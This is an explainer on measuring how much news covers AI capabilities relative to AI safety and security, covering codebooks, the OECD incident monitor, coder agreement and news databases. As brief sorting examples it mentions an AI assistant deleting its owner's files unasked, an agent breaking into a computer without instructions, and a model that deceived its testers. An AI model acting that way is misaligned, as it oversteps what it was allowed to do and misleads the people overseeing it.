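# Measuring media attention to AI capabilities relative to AI safety and security

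## What does a coverage ratio measure?

A coverage ratio compares how often the news covers two subjects. For artificial intelligence (AI), it is the number of articles in a given collection that discuss what AI systems can do, divided by the number that discuss their safety or security. A ratio of 5 to 1 means five articles on capabilities for each one on safety or security.

Capabilities coverage consists of articles mainly about what AI systems can do, such as model releases, test results and new uses. Safety coverage is about AI systems that behave in unintended or harmful ways, or about work to prevent this. Security coverage is about attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out with AI, and defences against either. For example, a story about a chatbot that passes a medical exam counts as capabilities, one about an AI assistant that deletes its owner's files unasked counts as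 safety, and one about criminals who clone voices counts as security. Plenty of AI news, such as stories about share prices or building permits for data centres, fits none of these categories.

### From articles to numbers

Such counts come from content analysis. *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) follows a textbook in defining the method as "the systematic and replicable examination of symbols of communication", in which researchers assign numbers to those symbols under valid rules. The method is common in communication research, and an earlier survey by the same four people found it in 23% of 2,534 articles from three leading journals.

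Measuring a coverage ratio for AI news takes four steps. First, researchers choose a corpus, the collection of articles they will study, such as those published by certain newspapers over certain years. Next, they write a codebook with rules for applying each label and for handling articles that fit two. People or language models then read the articles and apply the rules. Finally, the researchers count the articles under each label.

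A percentage of "all AI news" depends heavily on how researchers choose which articles to count. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched a commercial news archive for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They found 48,201 articles from January 2022 to early September 2024, but some were irrelevant, such as those about Air India. They then had a language model list three central topics for each article and kept only the 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five, that had AI among the three.

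To check a codebook, two or more people label the same articles separately, and the researchers measure how far their agreement exceeds chance. On one common scale, Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, as cited by Lacy and colleagues, advises relying on labels that score above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. Lacy and colleagues add that a story's topic is easier to label than its positive or negative leaning, which is a practical reason to base the ratio on topics. Coders can still agree perfectly when the codebook itself is flawed, for example if its rules put every story about faked videos under capabilities, and the resulting ratio would be misleading.

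### Why the amount of coverage might matter

These counts are useful only if the quantity of news affects readers. The main reason to think it does is agenda-setting, the hypothesis that the more news there is about an issue, the more important people take the issue to be. The hypothesis does not predict which side they will then take. In a line that researchers still repeat, from a 1963 book on the press and foreign policy, Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

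The first well-known test was McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they collected political news from the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political information. They sorted both the answers and the news into 15 categories. On the main campaign issues, the correlation between voters' priorities and the emphasis in the news was 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

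Those figures are startlingly high for social science, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The published breakdown names only five main issues, and a correlation over so few points comes out high fairly easily. McCombs and Shaw also wrote that their correlations did not prove the hypothesis. Voters and journalists might both have been responding to the same events, or editors might have been giving readers what they already cared about. McCombs and Shaw answered the first objection by arguing that voters had hardly any way to follow a national campaign except through the media, and the second by citing studies in which journalists and their audiences differed sharply about what was newsworthy. The first answer applies less well to AI, since many readers use chatbots themselves and don't learn about them only from newspapers.

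A decade later, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) described the evidence as still mixed, with continuing disagreement over which way the influence ran. Better evidence on direction came from a large field experiment, reported in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017). The researchers recruited 48 mostly small US outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates, so public interest could not have caused the timing. Over the week, national Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts. This shows that news affects public discussion, but the experiment did not measure how important people thought the subject was. It also did not vary the balance between two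 kinds of story on one subject, which is what a coverage ratio describes.

McCombs and Shaw compared whole issues, such as foreign policy and civil rights. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field later moved on to studying which attributes, or sides, of an issue the news makes prominent. If AI is the issue, what it can do and how it can go wrong are two of its attributes, so the ratio of coverage between them belongs with this later work.

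It is largely unknown whether any of this holds for AI news. Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies in *The coverage of AI in the news media* and identified, among other gaps, a lack of work connecting coverage of AI with public opinion of it. Quantity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Barabas and Jerit (2009) modelled what people learn from the news using the volume, breadth and prominence of stories, and volume was not the most important factor. A plain count gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a four-paragraph brief.

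### Ratio, share and growth

Let C be the number of capabilities articles in a corpus, S the number of safety and security articles, and N the number of all AI articles. Three different quantities then compete for the name "coverage":

- coverage ratio = C ÷ S
- safety and security share = 100 × S ÷ N
- growth of safety and security coverage = 100 × (S in year two − S in year one) ÷ S in year one

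Suppose that a corpus holds 10,000 AI articles in its first year and 20,000 in its second, with the following make-up.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles (N) | 10,000 | 20,000 | +100% |
| Capabilities articles (C) | 4,000 | 8,400 | +110% |
| Safety and security articles (S) | 800 | 1,400 | +75% |
| Safety and security share | 8% | 7% | −1 percentage point |
| Coverage ratio | 5 to 1 | 6 to 1 | up by a fifth |

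In this example, the number of articles on AI safety and security rose by 600 in the second year, but their share of AI news fell. A writer could correctly describe the coverage as growing or shrinking, depending on which measure they meant. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has found the same combination of rising counts and a falling share in real news.

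The share falls whenever safety and security articles increase more slowly than AI news as a whole, here 75% against 100%. The ratio rises whenever they increase more slowly than capabilities articles, here 75% against 110%. The share can easily fall during a boom. Sanguinetti cites two studies in which the number of AI articles rose about sixfold from the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the six months after. Any class of article had to grow about sixfold to keep its share, and one that quadrupled would have lost about a third of it.

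The ratio and the share can also move differently, because the ratio does not depend on N. In year one of the example, 5,200 articles, more than half, are about neither capabilities nor safety and security, and they do not affect the ratio. If the second year had brought 9,600 capabilities articles and 1,600 on safety and security, the safety and security share would have stayed at 8% while the ratio still went to 6 to 1, because capabilities articles would have made up more of the total and articles on other topics less.

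News coverage of the 1968 campaign shows how much the denominator matters. Foreign policy made up 10% of the prominent items that McCombs and Shaw counted, but about 45% of those on the five named issues, because much of the other prominent coverage was about the campaign itself, including rallies, tactics and who was ahead.

The ratio is also more sensitive to changes in the smaller count, which here is safety and security articles. Adding 200 of these to year one would lower the ratio from 5 to 4, while adding 200 capabilities articles would raise it only to 5.25. A few busy weeks of safety news, or a slightly broader definition of safety, can therefore change the ratio substantially.

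Count and share also behave differently in practice. *Balancing Act* (Weikert, 2013) examined general-election coverage in the *New York Times* and on NBC's evening news in four US presidential elections, measuring volume, share and tone separately. Total volume followed the election calendar in a similar pattern each time, while the candidates' shares of it fluctuated throughout. Changes in share and tone accompanied changes in the candidates' support, so relative attention provided information that total volume did not. However, the candidates were rivals in a single contest, and AI capabilities and safety are not rivals in that sense, because news coverage can leave a reader both more impressed by AI and more worried about it.

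### Framing and tone

Two newspapers could print the same number of articles on AI safety but frame the subject in opposite ways. One might treat each failure as a fault that engineers will fix, the other as proof that companies release products too early. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. It gives the example of an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 lives. 72% of subjects chose a programme over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die.

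Tone is simpler. It is how positive or negative the language is. Entman was wary of researchers who infer a text's meaning by adding up its positive and negative messages, because some messages are far more salient than others. A coverage ratio is open to a similar objection, because it records which topics articles cover but not how they interpret them.

Most published studies of AI news measure tone, frames or themes. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025), for instance, examines topics and sentiment. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note that research on AI in the press rarely focuses on risk. They used a language model to identify the negative impacts of AI described in articles from six countries and sort them into seven categories, from discrimination and economic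 harm to malicious use and system failures. This measures risk coverage, which is much broader than safety and security coverage because it includes any harm linked to AI. Their percentages do not yield a coverage ratio, because one article can appear in several categories and they did not count capabilities articles.

An article's tone does not show whether it is about capabilities or safety. An article on a new coding model can focus on the programmers who dread it, and an article on safety can report a method that catches dangerous behaviour before release. Sanguinetti's review found AI coverage predominantly positive, but this does not establish that the ratio is high. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading US dailies, found that coverage leaned towards everyday uses of AI, which would count as capabilities, but was cautious in tone. Coverage was more positive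 when developers or vendors were the only ones discussing their own tools.

Tone and framing can move in opposite directions. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) found that in 14,752 US articles from 2018 to 2024, the emotional tone grew slightly more negative while language about the future grew more positive. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have reported that the press was becoming either more negative or more positive about AI, depending on the measure.

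Part of the tone of AI news has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman identified the lesson each story conveyed and found that cautionary lessons were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American outlets than elsewhere. After they controlled for how negative the articles were overall, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They also kept a comparison set of articles that turned up in the search but were not really about AI. In North America, the modelled chance of a negative article was 40.8% in that set and 33.1% for AI news. A count of topics is less affected by tone, because a gloomy article about a new model still counts as an article about a new model. But editors who prefer bad news may also choose more safety stories, which would affect the count.

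## How should an article be sorted into capabilities, safety, security or neither?

The definitions of capabilities, safety and security coverage are enough to label the easy articles. A codebook also needs rules for articles that fit two of these classes, and for articles that link AI to some harm but fit none. Two research teams that read the same articles carefully could report ratios that differ by a factor of two because they wrote these rules differently.

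### A four-class codebook

In a simple codebook, coders answer three questions about each article. If every answer is no, the article goes under "neither".

| Is the article mainly about... | Class if yes | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| what an AI system can do? | Capabilities | Funding, share prices, construction of data centres |
| an AI system that behaved in an unintended or harmful way, or work to prevent this? | Safety | Harm that follows from someone's decision to use AI, such as job losses |
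| an attack on an AI system, an attack that people carried out with AI, or a defence against either? | Security | Hacking in which AI played no part |

To decide whether an article is mainly about a subject, a coder can imagine deleting every sentence on that subject. If a publishable story remains, the article is mainly about something else. For example, a review of a new phone with one paragraph on its unreliable AI assistant would still be publishable without that paragraph, so it is not safety coverage.

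Coders should answer all three questions even after a yes. If they stop at the first yes, the order of the questions determines how articles that fit more than one category are counted, and someone who reads only the published ratio will not know this.

Some sorting mistakes change the ratio of capabilities articles to safety and security articles more than others. Suppose a corpus has 400 capabilities articles and 80 on safety and security, a ratio of 5 to 1. Moving ten articles from safety to security doesn't change the ratio, because those two classes are counted together. Moving ten from "neither" to safety lowers it to about 4.4, and moving ten from capabilities to safety lowers it to about 4.3. Researchers therefore need firm rules for a story that might be about a product's strengths or its dangers, but they can count a story about an AI agent that breaks into a computer without instructions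 as either safety or security, since it is both a safety failure and an attack.

### How the OECD monitor labels news

The OECD runs a public database that automatically sorts AI news every day, and its entries make good test cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines the database's two labels. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, while a hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" harm. Harm covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

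The labelling works in five steps:

1. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events that carry an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving car. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to be neither incidents nor hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
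3. The same two models label the individual articles from their full text, and the event takes the most common label among them. If the models first called an event an incident but two of its three articles are hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article is an incident or a hazard, the event drops out.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
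5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The methodology page puts the output at about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and an average of 30 in another. The higher figure appears closer, because the monitor's running total rose by roughly 24 a day, from about 18,579 when the newest entries were from 22 October 2026 to about 19,533 when they were from 1 December. The OECD has also been relabelling older entries, which may account for part of the increase. The difference affects any quoted share, since 10 events in 1,000 is 1% of AI news events and 30 is 3%.

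A majority vote among article labels can hide a lot of disagreement. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to new models at the US government's direction, because officials feared that people would use them for cyberattacks. The OECD's entry for this event, *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, gives a label and a reason for each article. Of the first 28 articles, 17 are labelled "hazard" and 11 "complementary information", so the event's label is "hazard". The monitor uses "complementary information" for policy responses and updates, but the methodology page does not list it. Twice, two outlets ran a story under the same headline, and the model labelled one copy a hazard and the other complementary information.

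Some entries also duplicate an event already recorded, and others describe a general pattern rather than a single event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed both kinds. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for just four days, so later reports on the same event may start a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries described no actual harm.

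### Five hard cases

In October 2026, AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed this news three times in two days, twice as an incident and once as a hazard. The harm in the incident entries includes the outages that followed as website owners rushed to install fixes. The hazard entry's summary also mentions outages, but the labelling model's reason for choosing "hazard" is that no harm had occurred.

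In other cases, the two labels differ because the situation changed. The OECD's *AI Models Accelerate Vulnerability Discovery, Raising Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), from April, describes flaw-finding models that could plausibly lead to harm. By July, attackers had broken into organisations such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) describes direct harm.

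Coders using the four-class codebook don't have to decide whether an outage is harm, but the codebook needs a rule that fixing flaws found by AI counts as a defence, because PHP is not an AI system. An article mainly about the rush to install fixes is then security coverage, and one mainly about how the models found the flaws is capabilities coverage.

An article about a release delayed by safety tests should be classified by what the tests found. It is safety coverage if the model deceived its testers, and security coverage if testers feared that criminals would use the model to break into networks. Most of the June articles about the restricted models are security coverage. But one Spanish newspaper presented GPT-5.6 as the most advanced AI that its readers could not yet have, and an article like that may be mainly about what the model can do. Coders should therefore label each article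 separately instead of giving a whole event one label.

For lawsuits, the OECD's monitor often treats an allegation as harm. An entry of 1 December 2026 concerns parents in eight US states who sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, which they blame for cheating and weaker critical thinking. The entry is classed as an incident because of "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". A coder measuring topics can ignore whether the claim is true and label the lawsuit by the conduct it alleges. New Mexico's lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok allegedly produced sexual images of children, is safety coverage. The Gemini lawsuit is closer to "neither", because it is mostly about how schools and pupils use a tool that works as designed. An Australian class action over Meta's recommendation algorithms is harder to label, because the algorithms did what Meta built them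 to do, but the alleged harm to children comes directly from the algorithms' behaviour. Coders are likely to disagree about it unless the codebook includes it as a worked example.

When Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, mainly because of AI, the monitor recorded an incident. It recorded a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers over a decade as a hazard. Both labels fit the OECD's definitions, since job losses harm people and forecasts concern possible harm. In the four-class codebook both stories are "neither", because the harm comes from employers' decisions, though they still count as risk coverage. If a researcher used the monitor's entries to count safety and security news, the ratio of capabilities coverage to safety and security coverage would fall after every wave of layoffs blamed on AI, even if safety and security coverage had not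 changed.

The Chinese company Unitree showed a humanoid robot that could disarm attackers, lift cars and perform martial arts. An article about the robot is capabilities coverage unless it is mainly about the danger. The monitor listed the robot as a hazard because it could cause injury if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. The same reasoning would apply to almost any powerful machine, so a count of hazards will include some capabilities news. It will also include stories that fit none of the three categories. For example, the monitor labelled a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch a data centre into orbit as a hazard, partly because it might create space debris.

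| News | OECD label | Four-class codebook |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds flaws in PHP | Two incidents, one hazard | Security or capabilities, depending on the article |
| US restricts release of new models | Hazard | Mostly security |
| New Mexico sues xAI over Grok | Incident | Safety |
| Parents sue Google over Gemini | Incident | Neither |
| Barclays cuts jobs | Incident | Neither |
| Unitree shows a robot | Hazard | Capabilities |
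| Nvidia and SpaceX plan an orbiting data centre | Hazard | Neither |

### Articles that fit two classes

Some articles are equally about capabilities and danger. In October 2026, for example, the cybersecurity firm Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on water and electricity systems, and three of them succeeded nearly 90% of the time. An article about this test is capabilities coverage because it reports a test result, but it is also about attacks with AI, and even a careful reader couldn't say which is the main subject.

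Suppose a corpus has 1,000 articles, of which 400 are on capabilities only, 60 on safety or security only, 60 on both, and 480 on neither. The ratio depends on how the researchers treat the 60 overlapping articles. The last column of the table shows the result if the overlap doubles to 120 while the capabilities-only and safety-or-security-only counts stay the same.

| Rule for overlapping articles | Capabilities | Safety and security | Ratio | Ratio if the overlap doubles |
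|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as capabilities | 460 | 60 | 7.7 to 1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Leave out | 400 | 60 | 6.7 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Count half in each | 430 | 90 | 4.8 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Count in both | 460 | 120 | 3.8 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Count as safety and security | 400 | 120 | 3.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

The choice of rule can change the direction of a trend as well as the size of the ratio. If outlets publish additional overlapping articles, as in the last column, the ratio rises under the first rule and falls under the last rule. More news about tests for hacking skill could have this effect. If journalists instead added serious discussion of danger to stories about new models that they would have written anyway, the ratio would stay the same under the first rule and fall under the last.

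Researchers who code AI harms have handled overlap in different ways. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children one primary "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved in the harm, even when reports described several. *TACT* (2026), a procedure in which several language models code the same text, allows more than one code for each passage. For a coverage ratio, multiple labels are the safer choice, because researchers can publish the three counts (400, 60 and 60 here) and readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. If each article gets only one label, nobody can work out the size of the overlap without reading the articles again.

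### Borrowing labels from the MIT risk list

Researchers can borrow categories instead of writing their own. A popular source is the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe starting with an existing classification that seemed to fit well, trying to sort every risk into it, and changing the categories whenever a risk did not fit. The result has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, and draws on 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications.

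The domains are well defined and widely known, but they don't match the classes that a coverage ratio needs. "Privacy & security" combines attacks on AI systems, which are security coverage, with leaks of personal data, which are usually just risk coverage. "Malicious actors & misuse" groups cyberattacks and fraud carried out using AI with disinformation and surveillance. The domain for system safety and failures is closest to safety coverage, but it also includes the welfare and rights of AI systems. Job losses are easy to exclude because they belong to a socioeconomic and environmental domain.

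A domain's name can be misleading. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection of reported AI harms, lists 76 incidents under privacy and security and 283 under malicious actors and misuse. A researcher who took the first domain as "security" would miss every cyberattack and scam in the second. Combining the domains would give 359 incidents, nearly five times as many as the first alone, but would bring in privacy leaks and propaganda. Subdomains avoid most of this trouble, but their numbering has changed. In the paper by Slattery and colleagues, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, while the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the two, so researchers who store only the numbers could easily confuse scams with cyberattacks.

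A bigger limitation is that a list of risks has no category for ordinary capabilities news, so it can be used to count safety and security articles but not capabilities articles. The nearest subdomain is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", and a coder with only risk labels to choose from may well put the Unitree robot story there. The list also has no "neither" category, so Allaham and colleagues added the label "other" when they used the MIT domains to sort the negative impacts described in news articles.

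The MIT domains also describe types of risk, not types of harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to apply them to the AI Incident Database and noted that they had no specific categories for physical injury, financial loss or property damage. He added a separate scale to rate the severity of ten kinds of harm. The OECD instead grouped its monitor's entries into 14 themes for *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). All of these schemes are useful for sorting news about AI risks and incidents, but a study of the coverage ratio still has to define capabilities itself.

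### Do two coders agree?

Even a good codebook leaves room for judgement. Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 100 articles is safety coverage, with these results:

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 8 | 4 |
| Coder A: not safety | 4 | 84 |

The coders agreed on 92 of 100 articles, but most of those obviously had nothing to do with safety. They agreed on only 8 of the 16 articles that at least one coder labeled "safety".

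Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders agreed on 92% of articles, and each chose "safety" 12% of the time. If they had labeled articles at random at that rate, both would have chosen "safety" for 1.44% of articles (0.12 × 0.12) and "not safety" for 77.44% (0.88 × 0.88), so chance agreement is about 78.9%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.92 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or 0.62. If safety articles had made up half of the sample, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Raw agreement overstates how reliably coders label rare classes, and safety is usually a rare class in AI news.

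Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The coders disagreed on 8% of the articles. Together they gave 200 labels, 24 of them "safety", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 21.2% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.212, which is again 0.62 and below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. The two measures are usually close when there are two coders and complete data. Alpha also works with three or more coders, with articles that some coders skipped, and with ordered scales such as severity ratings.

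A sample of 100 articles is too small to measure agreement on a rare class reliably. If the coders had agreed that two of the disputed articles were about safety, one that only the first coder had labeled as safety and one that only the second had, kappa would have risen from 0.62 to 0.73.

Kappa and alpha also don't show whether one coder chooses a label more often than the other, which can greatly change a ratio. In the example, each coder found 12 safety articles, so their counts matched despite their disagreements. If only coder A had chosen "safety" for all eight disputed articles, coder A would have found 16 safety articles and coder B 8, so a ratio based on coder B's labels could be twice as high. Yet alpha would stay the same, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.63. Researchers should therefore publish each coder's totals next to the agreement score.

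Jiao and colleagues' study of children and AI gives an idea of how consistently people label this kind of material. Two members of the team independently labelled the incidents, 1,143 of which came from the OECD monitor, and the team measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no judgement about whether a report described a plausible worst case. The team therefore treated every finding that depended on failure modes as provisional. The coders disagreed most where the categories were open to dispute, such as between improper and malicious use of a system. That boundary is close to the one between safety and security, so disagreement about it would have little effect on a ratio that compares capabilities coverage with safety and security coverage combined. However, coders of AI news might not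 be more consistent about the boundary with capabilities.

Language models can serve as coders too, and they often agree with each other more than people do. In one application of *TACT*, three models from different companies sorted survey answers from 860 Microsoft developers into themes, and alpha averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.81. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model labelled each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes random errors, but not a consistent misreading of the codebook. Different models can also make the same mistake, so *TACT* requires researchers to check the labels themselves as well as calculate alpha. It also reports both the median alpha and the lowest for any code. The lowest matters here because a high average could hide poor agreement on safety.

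## Which articles should be counted?

Coders can label only the articles that a researcher has collected, so the coverage ratio depends on the corpus as well as the codebook. To build a corpus, the researcher chooses a news database, a list of outlets and a range of dates, then runs a search string, the combination of words that an article must contain. The researcher then applies a relevance filter, which removes articles that mention AI but are not about it, and decides what to do with copies of the same text. Each of these choices can change the ratio even when journalists publish the same news.

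### What the databases contain

Factiva, LexisNexis and ProQuest sell access to archives of articles licensed from publishers. Media Cloud, Event Registry and the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) gather articles automatically from news websites. Media Cloud and GDELT are free. Event Registry, which supplies articles to the OECD's monitor, charges for searches of older news.

*Evaluation of six news aggregator databases* (Gilbert, Kim and colleagues) compared archives that US university libraries offer and checked which had the ten US newspapers with the highest circulation in March 2023. Its findings fill the first three rows of the table below. The Media Cloud figures come from *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026). The figures for Event Registry and GDELT are older and come from *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016), which compared the two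 on ten days in 2015.

| Database | Outlets | Languages | Article text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factiva | 30,000 | 32 | Full text of all ten newspapers |
| LexisNexis (Nexis Uni) | 17,000 | Not stated | Full archive of two of the ten |
| ProQuest (U.S. Newsstream) | 1,272, all in the US | Not stated | Full text of nine of the ten |
| Media Cloud | About 26,000 active sites | Over 100 | Searchable, but not downloadable |
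| Event Registry | 20,754 sites | 14 | Full text |
| GDELT | 63,268 sites | About 64 a day | Links and labels, not articles |

The number of outlets is a poor guide to what a database contains. Nexis Uni has over ten times as many sources as U.S. Newsstream but far fewer of the big newspapers, and only abstracts of the *Wall Street Journal*. Databases often leave out news sites that have no print edition. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 14 of 47 such sites had content in any of four major subscription databases. This gap is serious for a study of AI because many technology publications exist only online.

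Paywalls also limit how much text is available. Media Cloud collects only what a site shows its software for free. Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues (2021) report in *Media Cloud* that in 2021 this meant whole articles from most outlets but only the first paragraph from the *Wall Street Journal*. If an article about a new model doesn't mention the model's dangers until the twelfth paragraph, a coder who sees only the opening will probably label it as capabilities coverage. Paywalls can also cut short Event Registry's texts, as *Free Access to World News* (2025) notes, and those texts may differ from GDELT's because one service captured an article before an edit and the other after it.

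Language coverage is also uneven. About 44% of Media Cloud's stories are in English, and its search does not properly support languages such as Chinese, so it is a poor tool for studying how the Chinese press covers AI. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), which used GDELT to measure coverage of 22 conflicts, warns that GDELT has a strong bias towards English.

The databases overlap little. Kwak and An found 13,867 websites that appeared in both GDELT and Event Registry, but Event Registry lacked 40.3% of the most active tenth of GDELT's websites. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) examined two free collections over the first half of 2023. Each had about 100 million articles, but only 5.4% of the websites were in both. Common Crawl News also included over 92,000 pages from Nike's website, most of them product announcements and press releases. If a corpus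 included AI companies' websites in the same way, it would contain many "articles" about capabilities that were not written by journalists.

Different news databases can still produce similar results. Kwak and An ranked countries by how many articles mentioned them, and the rankings from GDELT and Event Registry had a correlation of 0.867. The ratio of capabilities coverage to safety and security coverage may vary more between databases, because a few specialist outlets can supply much of the safety and security news.

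A review of content analyses from 2015 to 2020 found that few justified their choice of database or mentioned its limits, according to Syracuse University's *Liebler co-authors paper on news content analysis*. The same researchers compared five databases and found that they differed considerably in how many stories they had and how they covered one news event. Roy, Faulkner and Finlay (2007) argued in *Hard or Soft Searching?* that studies need to describe how they selected articles so that others can compare the results.

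### When the database changes

A trend in the ratio may come from changes in the database rather than in news coverage. Gilbert and colleagues found that vendors often add or drop titles without notice because their contracts with publishers change. For example, U.S. Newsstream's index of *The Oregonian* stops in September 2018.

The free databases have gaps too. Media Cloud's overall story volume has declined since 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Bermejo and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that more sites may be blocking automated collection because of generative AI, or that fewer sites offer the feeds Media Cloud reads. A raw count of AI articles would understate the growth in AI coverage over this period. Media Cloud also reports matching stories as a percentage of everything the chosen outlets published, which partly corrects for the decline.

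A collection failure left a gap in GDELT's main article records from 14 June to 2 July 2025. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, rebuilt 281,620 of the missing records from web archives, about 14% of the expected number, and advises against using them for complete counts. The failure directly affected security research. The University of Maryland, which uses GDELT to find cyberattacks for a public database, estimated that it had 40 to 60 fewer records for June than expected.

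If a database loses a random 20% of its articles, the ratio hardly changes, because capabilities coverage and safety and security coverage both shrink by about a fifth. Losing particular outlets or weeks can distort the ratio. Some newspaper chains have blocked GDELT's software for months at a time, and Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, excluded the affected outlets for those months. A simpler protection is to count only outlets that the database covers throughout the study, and to check each outlet's monthly total for sudden drops.

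Article counts for past dates can change. In November 2022, Media Cloud (2022) warned that its story counts for late December 2021 to mid-January 2022 were unreliable. It has since rebuilt its system and reprocessed the whole archive, so the same search may now give a different count. Researchers should record the date of each search and keep the list of articles it returned.

### Search strings and relevance filters

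*Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006), which used cancer news as its example, proposes judging a search string by two measures:

- recall = relevant articles that the string finds ÷ all relevant articles in the database
- precision = relevant articles that the string finds ÷ all articles that it finds

A search for "AI safety" has low recall for safety coverage because the phrase is the name of a research field, and reporters usually describe what happened instead. Articles about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's self-harm, an agent that deleted a company's files or a model that deceived its testers may never use the phrase. The search's precision is also imperfect, because it finds articles about AI cameras that improve road safety and product announcements in which a company mentions its commitment to AI safety.

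Low recall is especially damaging when researchers use separate strings for each class. Ignoring false hits:

measured ratio = true ratio × (recall for capabilities ÷ recall for safety and security)

Suppose a database has 400 articles on capabilities and 100 on safety and security, a ratio of 4 to 1. A search for popular model names finds 80% of the capabilities articles, or 320, while a search for "AI safety" finds 20% of the safety and security articles, or 20. The measured ratio is then 16 to 1, four times the true ratio.

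It is safer to collect all AI news with one broad search string and let coders sort it. But a string with only "AI" and "artificial intelligence" misses some stories, such as a report on a robotaxi crash that mentions only "self-driving cars". Adding "chatbot", "deepfake" and the names of well-known models would help. To test the string, researchers can read a random sample of non-matching articles from the same outlets.

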